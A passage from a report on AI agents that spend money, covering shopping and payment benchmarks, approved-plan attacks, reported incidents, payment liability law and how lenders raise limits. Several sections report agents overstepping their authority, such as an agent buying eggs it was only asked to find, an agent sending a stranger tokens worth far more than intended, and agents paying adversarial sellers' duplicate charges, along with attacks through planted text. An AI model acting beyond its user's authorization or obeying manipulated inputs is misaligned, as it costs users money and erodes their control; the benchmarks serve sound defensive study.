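Each model tried each task three times, and all three attempts succeeded in only 34.2% of cases. A user who watches an agent make one good purchase therefore learns little about whether the next one will be good. Visa, which sells services for agent purchases, has not yet extended the benchmark to checkout and payment.

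Users can avoid some of these errors by stating what they want in full. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), another shopping benchmark, seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on requests with at most one implicit requirement and 27.2% on requests with three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not cause a similar drop. The studio would do better to give its agent the cartridge's product code than to ask for "toner for the office printer".

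### The Agent Money Benchmark

Even an agent that knows exactly what to buy can pay a dishonest seller too much. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how 12 models handle such sellers by giving each model the same 80 payment tasks. In a typical task, a client asks for a financial calculation and sets a budget. The agent buys the data it needs from simulated sellers, then submits its answer and an expense report. The payments are real USDC transfers, made through x402 and settled on the Solana blockchain.

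The agent can compare a quote with the seller's listed price, check whether the quote has expired, and look through its earlier purchases. It decides which of these checks to make. Afterwards, ordinary code compares the charges on the blockchain with the quotes, the deliveries and the expense report.

Chen and colleagues grouped the tasks by their main difficulty. Adversarial tasks contain traps, such as a seller that charges twice:

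| Main difficulty | Tasks | Runs across 12 models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 27 | 324 | 85.2% |
| Buying data within a budget | 27 | 324 | 93.8% |
| Adversarial transactions | 26 | 312 | 65.7% |

The models failed 175 of the 960 runs, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. The main cause was a duplicate payment in 55 of the failed runs, a price above the listed one in another 55, and a wrong final answer in 25. The causes of the other 40 failures included expired quotes, unapproved sellers, bad data, incorrect expense reports and unfinished tasks.

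Requests to pay again were the most effective trap. Agents encountered 108 of them and paid 52 times (48.1%). They accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 encounters (17.5%).

An agent can keep to its budget and still spend badly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 adversarial ones (26.9%). Sellers asked it nine times to pay again for data it had already bought, and it paid every time. A company that tested only whether the model stayed within budget would have missed these failures. Beam 1.0, another of the models, did worse on budget tasks (85.2%) but much better on adversarial ones (61.5%).

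In one task with a budget of $0.024, Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5 had each made 12 purchases of $0.001 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and passed with a total of $0.022. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001 and failed, although it spent less, $0.013 in total.

On cost alone, Sonnet made the better choice here. But an agent that pays whenever a seller asks gives the seller a reason to ask again, and the next charge may be more than a tenth of a cent. A budget can't detect this problem, because Sonnet still had $0.011 left.

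GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, but GPT-6 Luna passed two of them.

Software outside the model could also catch many of these errors. Repeat charges and charges above the listed price made up 112 of the 141 times a trap worked. Chen and colleagues recommend granting a model authority according to its measured performance and checking receipts and prices before each payment. A wallet that receives only an address and an amount can't make these checks, so the software also needs the item, the listed price and the earlier receipts.

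The benchmark has several limits:

- The sums are tiny. Sonnet's payment tasks cost an average of $0.44 each, mostly to run the model, so a repeated charge of $0.001 was hardly worth investigating. The results don't show whether models take more care with $1,000.
- Each model attempted each task once. Given how often models in Visa's benchmark failed a task they had already passed, a second round could produce different results.
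- The simulated sellers share one receiving wallet, so the tests can't show how well a list of allowed addresses would protect the client.
- Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which runs the service through which they tested the models.

The success rates also depend on how many traps the tasks contain, so a failure rate of 34.3% on adversarial tasks isn't an estimate of how often agents lose money on ordinary purchases.

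A second part of the study shows a cost that payment limits usually don't cover. The same 12 models answered 76 financial research questions with live data, under a budget that capped only the data purchases. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, but running the model cost $2.20, more than 300 times as much.

Models that spent the same amount also produced very different answers. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same price data. GLM scored 87 out of 100, and Luna scored zero because its reported prices failed a required check.

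Chen and colleagues combine both parts into an estimate of how much of every $100 each model wastes. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest figure, $21.0, and GPT-6 Luna the highest, $70.8. A failed payment task counts as waste at its full cost, even if the only error was a duplicate charge of $0.001, and a research answer that scores 80 counts as 20% waste. The figures therefore don't show how much money was lost to dishonest sellers. For Fable, $19.60 of the $21.0 comes from points it missed on research questions.

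### Approved payments for an outdated plan

An agent can also make a wrong payment that the user approved in advance. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies batches of payments that the user may still revise. In its example, an agent must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the user approves the four original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. This approves five possible plans, one with no change and four with one change each.

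Later, the user's firm decides to send the 12 units to the alternative recipient. If the payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision, the system still has to accept all five plans. An attacker who controls the agent can then mix payments from different plans. Each payment has an approved recipient, an approved amount and a valid signature.

Ordinary payments can go wrong in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which lost $544 to a duplicate payment because somebody cashed the original check before the university stopped it.

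One protection is to cap the total amount that can go to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units, because the firm may need to redirect the largest payment. But a cap of 12 also lets the attacker redirect all three small payments of 4 units each. ActWithin instead limits the number of payments that can go to alternative recipients, in this case to one.

| Limit on alternative recipients | Wrong payments the attacker can make | Total |
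|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 |
| One payment | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to one alternative | 16 |

No rule can reduce the 16 units further unless the system learns which plan is current. The attacker can carry out the approved plan that redirects one of the small payments. The system can't reject those payments, because they would be correct if the firm had chosen that plan.

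The same comparison works for larger batches. Let q be the number of changes the user allows, and suppose that a change affects only the recipient and not the amount. The most that can go to the wrong recipients is:

with a limit on the number of changes: the sum of the 2q largest payments

with a cap on the amount: H + K

H is the sum of the q largest payments, which is also the lowest cap that permits every approved plan. K is the largest total the attacker can make from the remaining payments without exceeding H. In the example, H and K are both 12, so the cap permits 24 wrong units, while the two largest payments add up to 16.

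Zheng and colleagues prove that limiting the number of changes blocks none of the approved plans, and that no other rule with the same information has a lower worst-case loss. The proof assumes that one trusted system checks every payment and counts the changes, that the user has approved every combination of up to q changes, and that the system can't identify which combination is current. If all the payments can wait until the system has verified the plan, waiting is better because it reduces the possible loss to zero.

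How much the method helps depends on the amounts. It has no advantage over the cap if all the payments are equal or if at least half of them may change. For four payments with one change, the greatest possible reduction is one third, which is exactly what the 12-4-4-4 example achieves. The tests found smaller reductions:

| Test | Reduction in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 356,613 simulated amounts from IBM's AMLSim, in batches of 16 to 64 with a quarter changeable | 16.23–16.88% |
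| 1,980 amounts from prepared payment scenarios, with the same batch sizes and share of changes | 10.12–12.52% |
| 760 original payment sequences from those scenarios, with one change | 2.69% |
| One batch of eight payments with two changes, run locally on MetaMask's wallet software | 13.74% |

In the MetaMask test, which used test money, both limits let all 37 approved plans finish. The largest wrong total fell from 93,962 to 81,056 wei, a tiny unit of ether.

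The percentages compare worst cases, so they don't estimate how much a firm would save. Zheng and colleagues added larger batches and more permitted changes after early results showed small gains. They call the study exploratory, and its best figures show where the method helps rather than what a typical firm should expect. Three of the four authors work for FluxA, a payments company.

A firm may not need new software to use this idea, because an ordinary limit on the number of payments gives the same protection if it covers exactly the alternative recipients. However, the correct payment could still be blocked if an attacker uses up the one permitted change first, because the system would then refuse the firm's real change.

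ActWithin has not been combined with AP2, whose documentation still described version 0.2 on 20 November 2026. A combined system would need a way to identify which payments are alternatives to each other, and someone would have to keep the shared count, as with AP2's budgets.

### Valid payments that add up to the wrong result

Zhang and colleagues criticize delegated authority more broadly in their April 2026 survey. A payment system checks each transaction against its rules but relies on whatever produced the transaction being trustworthy. An agent that is mistaken or under an attacker's control can make a series of payments that each pass but together, through repetition, splitting or timing, exceed what the user meant to allow. Several agents can also divide the payments so that each agent stays within its own rules.

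Spending rules can capture cumulative spending, so the survey's claim that they don't is overstated. Its own classification includes cumulative limits, and wallets such as Circle's keep running totals. But a running total doesn't show what the money was for, so the criticism still applies to the purpose of the spending.

Suppose a faulty sensor reports to the studio's agent every week that the printer is out of toner. The agent buys a $70 cartridge each time and spends at most $350 a month, which is within the $500 budget. After a year, the studio has spent $3,640 on 52 cartridges and used perhaps a few of them.

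Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems consider how much an agent has spent, how often and with whom, and tighten its permissions when its behavior changes. That could catch an agent that suddenly starts ordering every day. It probably wouldn't catch the faulty sensor if the agent had ordered every week from the start, because its behavior wouldn't change. To find that fault, somebody would have to compare the orders with the toner the studio used.

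The agent can also accept bad terms while staying within its spending limit. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a user who asks for a holiday for less than $3,000. The agent could choose a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges, all within the budget. If the user has to cancel, the nonrefundable fare may matter more than the price. The protocol records the terms the merchant offered and the ones the agent accepted, and pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

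An attacker can exploit the same gap between what a user wants and what a limit checks. Thoughtworks reports that researchers have manipulated the information that AP2 shopping agents base their purchases on.

### Losses in real use

There is much less evidence of losses outside tests. The cases below are single incidents, mostly known from press reports, and they don't show how often agents lose money.

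The largest reported sum involves an error that a transaction cap would have stopped. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens to a stranger who had asked it for money. The agent then posted that it had meant to send four dollars, according to the cryptocurrency news site HodlFM. HodlFM valued the tokens at about $441,788, but this overstates the loss, since the recipient sold them for only a little over $40,000. The agent could still make payments afterwards, and ForkLog reports that in the following hours it sent some users $500 worth of tokens for tasks such as writing a poem.

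An agent can also commit its user to a price without paying it. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot in Davos during the World Economic Forum. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. A card limit might have blocked the payment, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from agreeing to the fee.

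The best-documented of these losses is also the smallest. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a reporter asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator instead bought a dozen and had them delivered for $31.43. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the purchase as unauthorized, though its entry relies on the reporter's account.

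The agent paid a high price for a dozen eggs, but its main error was buying them at all. A $50 approval threshold would have allowed the purchase, while a wallet that required approval for every purchase would have stopped it. Fortune (2026) describes the same problem with an agent that was supposed to find a shirt but not buy it. Even accurate payment records may not connect the charge to the user's request, because each company can verify only its own part of the transaction.

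## Who bears the loss when an agent spends wrongly?

Suppose a user in the United States tells a shopping agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes for no more than $200, and the agent buys the wrong pair for $190. The user gives a second agent the same instruction, and it spends $260.

The bank will probably hold the user responsible for both purchases. Under US law, the $200 limit matters little once the user has given the agent the means to pay. The user may still recover some money from the shop or the agent's provider, depending partly on how the agent paid.

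### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, a federal rule published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the rule's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account.

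One comment covers a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make them. An agent with the user's debit card number is much like the co-worker, so the user bears the whole $260.

The regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. This probably doesn't help the user recover the loss. If the company behind the agent counts as the person, the user gave that company the card number. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment themselves. Both readings are inferences. According to a legal article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' publications, courts have yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

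To end this liability, the user has to tell the bank. If the user tells only the agent to stop, and it spends another $260 the next day, the user is liable for that payment too. If the user tells the bank first, the payment is unauthorized, as long as the user gets no benefit from it.

Fraud can change who bears the loss. A transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If planted text makes the agent reveal the card number and a thief uses it, the user has a good case for a refund. But if the text persuades the agent to pay the thief the same amount itself, the user might not get a refund, because the bank can argue that the agent had the user's permission to pay and merely exceeded it.

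### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, defines authority more broadly. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorized only if the other person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the person may act. Whether it exists in a given case depends on state law.

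Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. If a stranger orders shoes online with only the card details, the cardholder owes nothing. But Regulation Z's official comments treat a co-worker who exceeds their authority the same way Regulation E does, so these protections probably don't cover the $260 purchase.

Credit cards do give the user a second protection. If a merchant fails to resolve a dispute over goods, the cardholder can raise the same claim against the issuer and withhold payment. Four conditions apply:

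- The cardholder has first tried in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant.
- The purchase cost more than $50.
- It took place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase took place.
- The cardholder still owes money for it. Payments count toward other purchases first, so a user who has paid $310 of a $500 bill can still withhold the full $190 for the shoes.

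The last three conditions rarely matter if the claim itself is weak, because the rule only lets the user raise a claim that is valid against the merchant. The user has such a claim if the agent ordered the right shoes and the shop sent a different pair. But if the agent ordered the wrong pair, the shop delivered what the agent bought, and the user may have to rely on the shop's return policy.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases, but doesn't give the conditions.

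### Business payments

A company that pays by bank transfer has less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs these payments. In Arizona's version, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* gives the bank two ways to hold a customer to a payment order. The first applies if the customer authorized the order or is bound by it under the law of agency.

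The second applies when the bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure, such as a login and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith, the order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized". So if the design studio's agent logs in correctly and sends $260, the bank can generally charge the studio without proving that the agent had authority to spend that much.

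Regulation Z's $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use covers business credit cards as well as consumer ones, but an issuer that provides at least ten cards for an organization's employees can agree on different terms with that organization. The right to withhold payment over faulty goods covers only consumer purchases.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss between the user and the bank or issuer.

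| Payment | Wrong shoes for $190 | Purchase for $260 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card or bank transfer | User | User, unless the bank already knew that the agent's authority had ended |
| Consumer credit card | User, unless there is a valid claim against the shop | User, with the same two exceptions |
| Business bank transfer | User | User, if the agent had authority or the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

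Neither regulation directly addresses a case where the bank had agreed to enforce the $200 limit, so it isn't clear how the rules apply. A user who set that limit on a virtual card could argue that the issuer knew the agent had no authority to spend $260. The user's case would be much weaker if they had mentioned the limit only to the agent.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. A user who approves each payment this way would have a chance to notice the $260 charge, but could easily approve $190 for the wrong shoes.

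Banks normally have to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK's 2017 regulations follow the same model, with a limit of £35.

A payment counts as authorized if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. It is harder to say whether a general permission given to an agent covers a purchase that breaks its instructions. The bank could also argue that giving an agent a banking password was grossly negligent.

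ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* reports that the UK's NatWest joined Bank of America and other lenders in calling for stronger safeguards. The lenders want companies to disclose when AI takes part in a transaction, and they warn that customers may not know whom to contact when a purchase goes wrong.

### When the merchant or the agent's provider pays

An issuer that refunds the user can often pass the loss on. According to the Mondaq article on agency law, the issuer can use a chargeback to recover the money from the merchant's bank, and ultimately from the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the user authorized the purchase. This may be difficult for a merchant that never saw the user's instructions to the agent.

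Another legal alert on Mondaq warns merchants that customers who dislike what the agent chose may report it as a delivery failure. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of authorization disputes to the agent's provider, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks also risks penalties or losing its payment processor. Some retailers have taken a firm position in advance. Target, for example, treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS.

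Lawyers disagree about how much of this is settled. The alert describes the dispute between user and bank as "largely settled" in the bank's favor. According to the alert, the main uncertainty is between the user and the agent's provider, where the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every condition the user stated, but the user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

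The same difficulty arises when an agent buys the wrong shoes. If the user named the exact model, the agent broke its instructions, but if the user asked only for "good running shoes", the provider can say that the agent did what it was told. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* describes a similar purchase and leaves open whether the user authorized it.

The $260 purchase gives the user a clearer claim against the provider, but the provider may try to exclude that claim in its terms of service. At a banking industry event in November 2026, a New York state enforcement attorney warned that such terms might not fully protect the makers of agents, because consumers could bring product liability claims (Jon Hill, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, 2026).

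A New York enforcement attorney also spoke that month on a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The panel also discussed how the grounds for disputing purchases differ between credit and debit cards, and the risk that a shopping task gives an agent more account access than it needs.

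Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports that an Amazon Pay executive proposed a similar division in India. A customer who fails to set appropriate safeguards could be responsible for the loss. If the customer gave clear consent and the agent went beyond it, the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay. That company would then pay for the $260 purchase, while responsibility for the $190 purchase would depend on how precisely the customer described the shoes.

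These are proposals, and US officials have not settled on a rule. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant Treasury secretary, declined to say who should be responsible for an agent's unauthorized transfer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers in September that AI creators should be liable for what they build. In June, New York's financial regulator was also working out how its existing consumer protections apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

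### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for providers

Card networks can impose duties on agents' providers without waiting for new laws. According to the Mondaq alert on disputes between users and providers, Visa's 2026 rules require a provider to:

- register with the network;
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce controls that match what the user allowed; and
- keep records of the authorization and the details of each transaction.

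Under these rules, the second agent's provider should have had a control that stopped the $260 purchase. The first agent's $190 purchase would pass a control on the amount, so its provider would need the record of the instruction to show whether the agent bought the right shoes.

Following a card network's rules probably protects a provider from fines, but the user can still sue the provider for breach of contract. Visa may fine a provider that breaks its rules, but the fine doesn't refund the user.

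The alert says Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance, but doesn't list its requirements separately. Mastercard's website describes a safeguard in which a human is present when the payment is authorized or has "previously authorized specific payment". On a strict reading, a general permission to spend up to $200 on shoes might not be enough, because the user hasn't approved a specific purchase. But the website describes this as good practice rather than a network rule, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent does let an agent choose a purchase within the user's conditions.

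### What a signed mandate can prove

A signed mandate gives the parties better evidence than a chat log that only the agent's provider holds. If the user signed a limit of $200 and the merchant signed a cart for $260, anyone can compare the two documents and see that the agent exceeded its authority. The mandate also shows which companies received the limit and should have refused the payment.

For the $190 purchase, the same mandate proves the agent's mistake if it names the right model. But if it specifies only "running shoes, up to $200", it may hurt the user, because it is signed evidence that the purchase was allowed.

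A valid signature doesn't prove that the user read the mandate or that the agent translated the request correctly. It proves even less if the agent's provider signed on the user's behalf.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, suggests that the provider keep the user's original words with the rule the user approved. Investigators could then check whether a request for "this model in blue" had become a rule allowing "running shoes". He also proposes a task reference, a temporary number that every company would record, so that the shop's order and the card charge could be matched to the same request.

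Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how someone can retrieve it. An open mandate may expire after an hour, but the user might not notice the wrong charge until the statement arrives weeks later.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would address part of this. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. But it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's request to the shop and the payment company.

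Until such records exist, the result may depend on who kept the best evidence. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* expects that in many important disputes, deciding who pays will be inseparable from deciding what each side can prove. Users can help their case by saving their instructions, limits and approvals.

### Banks that block outside agents

Several large US financial companies have decided not to let outside agents into customers' accounts at all. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes announcements by JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup between 13 and 16 October 2026. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts by unauthorized agents to move clients' money each week. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share information such as balances through approved connections that can't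 move money.

One reason is security, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer, has the same permissions and leaves no separate record. Banks also have a commercial reason, because agents could automatically move customers' savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

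Wells Fargo allows agents but puts the risk on the customer. Under terms effective 24 November 2026, it treats every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, adds that customers must withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until the bank has been told.

These terms change little for the two shoe purchases, because Regulation E already makes the user liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. The demand for proof is newer. One consultant asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop, but it carried on.

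Citigroup's new terms go further and, according to Realtid, make customers bear the loss even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, although the terms don't apply to Citigroup's own agents. Such clauses can't override the law, so if a thief used a leaked login to take money from a consumer's account, the customer could still argue that the transfer was unauthorized under Regulation E.

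Blocking logins doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using a card. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents already shop with cards from Citigroup, Bank of America and Capital One when customers allow it. JPMorgan blocks agents that use its customers' card details, but executives at other banks say agents are difficult or impossible to detect.

Stripe's one-time virtual cards offer a way around JPMorgan's block, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. Merchants complain that the cards count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, so merchants bear part of the cost of this safer payment method.

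### Who sets the limit and who pays

A lender that lets a customer borrow $200 loses up to $200 if the customer defaults, so it has a reason to choose the limit carefully. With an agent, the user often chooses the limit, the issuer or wallet company enforces it, and the provider's software decides what to buy. The loss usually falls on the user, sometimes on the merchant, and less often on the issuer or provider.

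The user has good reason to keep the limit low, but little information about how often the agent makes mistakes. The provider knows much more about this because it can see thousands of purchases, but it may earn more when the agent spends more.

Suppose a provider earns 1% of each purchase, and there is a 2% chance that the agent wastes the full amount it is allowed to spend. Raising the limit from $200 to $260 can earn the provider another $0.60 per purchase:

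1% × $60 = $0.60

It also raises the expected loss by twice as much:

2% × $60 = $1.20

If the user bears the loss from the agent's mistakes, the provider benefits from recommending the higher spending limit. If the provider has to refund the loss, the increase costs it more than it earns, so it has a reason to wait until the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Banks could also set the limits. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes a panelist who expects consumers' agents to need permissions and limits set by banks, as corporate payment software already has. A bank would have the same reason to be careful as a lender only if it had to pay when the agent spent wrongly, and under terms like Wells Fargo's, the customer would still pay.

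## How and why do lenders raise limits slowly?

A lender has to set the first limit when it knows least about the borrower. On credit cards, that limit varies widely with the customer's credit score.

CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025) reports that the average limit on a new general purpose card in the United States was slightly above $6,000 in 2024. New cardholders in the top tier of credit scores got about $12,000, while those with near-prime scores (620 to 659) got about $2,500.

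In July 2024, 1.3% of general purpose cards got a higher limit. At that pace, a card would get an increase about once every six years or a little over. Issuers make most increases without being asked, and large banks gave about 3% of accounts such an increase each quarter in 2024. Cardholders can also ask for one, but issuers approved only about a third of these requests, according to the CFPB's 2017 report.

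The CFPB counts the increases but doesn't give their size in dollars. At the end of 2024, the average limit was $8,400 on all open general purpose cards and $6,000 on new ones. For near-prime cardholders, the figures were $3,300 and $2,500. Past increases probably explain some of the difference, but closing defaulted accounts, which tend to have lower limits, might also contribute.

According to the CFPB, issuers can start riskier customers on lower limits and raise them after the customers repay reliably. But large issuers raise limits more often for people with middling credit scores than for those with the highest or lowest. This makes commercial sense. The average cardholder used only 23% of their available credit in 2023, so a higher limit for someone with an excellent score may never earn the issuer any interest. Cardholders with the lowest scores used more than 90%, so they could soon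 borrow all of a $1,000 increase, adding to the issuer's risky debt.

In the United States, an issuer must consider whether a customer can afford the minimum payments before raising a limit, even if the customer has a good record. After the first year, most large issuers also need updated income information before they raise a limit on their own initiative. Issuers can lower a limit without the customer's consent, and since late 2022 they have done so more often for customers with prime or lower scores. They have much less freedom to raise the interest rate on money a customer already owes, so changing the limit is an important way for them to respond to new information.

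Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people who often have no collateral or credit record, commonly offer larger loans as borrowers repay earlier ones. A market trader might borrow $100, repay it, and then qualify for $150 and later $225. Each loan is a separate contract, so the lender can stop after any of them.

Raising limits slowly can work because repayment gives the lender evidence about the borrower, and the prospect of more credit gives the borrower a reason to repay.

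### What a lender learns from repayment

Suppose a lender has 1,000 new borrowers it cannot tell apart. Of these, 800 always repay. The other 200 each have a 50% chance of defaulting in any period, and a borrower who defaults gets no more credit.

In the first period, 100 of the unreliable borrowers default. The other 100 repay and now look just like the reliable ones. Another 50 default in the second period and 25 in the third. That leaves 825 borrowers with clean records, of whom 800, or about 97%, are reliable.

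Suppose the lender accepts an expected loss of $20 per borrower in each period, and a borrower who defaults keeps the full limit. The lender can then set the limit with this rule:

limit = $20 ÷ chance of default

At first, the chance of default is 20% × 50% = 10%, so the limit is $200. As more of the unreliable borrowers drop out, the limit can rise:

| Clean periods so far | Reliable share | Chance of default in the next period | Limit |
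|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | $200 |
| 1 | 88.9% | 5.6% | $360 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9% | $680 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 1.5% | $1,320 |

If the lender had offered everyone $1,320 from the start, the first 100 defaults would have cost it $132,000 instead of $20,000. But the low starting limit also holds 800 reliable people to $200 when the lender could safely have offered them more.

A clean record is stronger evidence of reliability when unreliable borrowers default often. If they default only 10% of the time, most of them still have clean records after three periods, and the share of reliable borrowers among those with clean records rises only from 80% to about 85%. The lender could start with a higher limit of $1,000 but could raise it only to about $1,300.

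The calculation also assumes that a higher limit doesn't make anyone more likely to default. If that assumption is wrong, the rule soon allows limits that are far too high. After ten clean periods, it would allow about $164,000, and a borrower who reliably repaid $200 might behave differently with that much money.

Lenders can also use what they learn to adjust the interest rate instead of the loan size. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) models borrowers who each need exactly $1 per period. Lenders see only whether a borrower has ever defaulted, and they charge enough interest to cover expected defaults. If the 1,000 borrowers above were in this model, and lenders needed only to break even, the interest rate would start at 11.1%. It would fall to 5.9% after one period without a default, 3.0% after two and 1.5% after three.

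Bank notes from before the Civil War provide evidence that lenders learn this way. Private banks in the United States issued their own notes, which holders could redeem at the bank, so anyone who held a note was in effect lending to the bank. *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (1996) finds that notes from new banks traded at an extra discount, which fell as the banks proved they could redeem them. Lenders also learned more precisely once information traveled faster by telegraph and railroad. This supports the learning argument, but lenders responded by changing the price they put on the notes, so it doesn't show how well a rising limit works.

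A small first limit also helps protect the lender from new borrowers who are not who they claim to be. In 2024, about 89% of the credit card identity theft reports that consumers sent to the Federal Trade Commission concerned new accounts. The CFPB explains that fraud is harder to catch on new accounts because the issuer has no account history to compare it with. The 89% is a share of reports, not dollars, but it may help explain why an issuer would be especially careful with an account's first limit.

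### Why a borrower repays

The learning calculation treats reliability as a fixed trait. But a borrower may also repay because it pays to do so, in which case the size of the limit matters. A borrower who cares only about money repays when

L ≤ δ × V

- L is the amount the borrower could keep by defaulting. If the lender can recover some of the debt, L is smaller than the debt.
- V is the value of keeping access to credit, measured at the start of the next period. It includes only the benefit to the borrower after interest and fees, not the full amount they can borrow.
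- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar in the next period. It is lower for impatient borrowers, and for those who expect to lose the credit soon anyway.

Suppose a card is worth $50 per period to its holder, who expects to keep it indefinitely, and δ is 0.95. The value of future credit is then

δ × V = 0.95 × $50 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $950

The first three limits in the table, $200, $360 and $680, are all below $950, so this borrower would repay. After three periods without a default, the lender would conclude that the borrower was probably reliable, although the borrower had repaid only because the limits were low. At the fourth limit, $1,320, the borrower would gain $370 by defaulting. The limit therefore has to stay below $950, however good the repayment record looks.

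A higher limit can also make future credit more valuable. If doubling the limit doubled both that value and the gain from defaulting, the borrower would still repay. But most people can use only so much credit. Someone who needs $1,000 for occasional car repairs gets little extra benefit from a $10,000 limit, although they could default on the full $10,000. Once the benefit stops growing, further increases only make default more tempting.

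If the borrower knows that this loan is the last one, V is zero and future credit gives no reason to repay any amount. The lender then has to rely on other protections, such as collateral, the courts or the borrower's honesty.

Diamond shows how this incentive can grow over time. In his model, some borrowers can invest only in a safe project, some only in a risky one, and some can choose between the two in each period. The risky project sometimes pays more but is worth less on average. A borrower who chooses it keeps the gain if it succeeds, while the lender bears much of the loss if it fails.

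If many of the borrowers are risky, borrowers of the third type may gamble at first. Interest rates are high for anyone without a record, so these borrowers make little profit from a safe project and have little to lose from being cut off. Those lucky enough not to default get lower rates. Future credit then becomes worth protecting, so they switch to safe projects. Near the end of the model, when little future credit remains, they gamble again.

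In Diamond's model, a borrower's incentive to make a good impression can be weakest at the start. This gives lenders a reason to use other safeguards with new borrowers, such as closer monitoring or stricter loan terms.

The threat to cut off credit is credible in this model because carrying it out is in the lenders' own interest. A default shows that the borrower isn't the safe type, and lending to any other type would lose money. For the threat to work, every new lender must be able to see the default.

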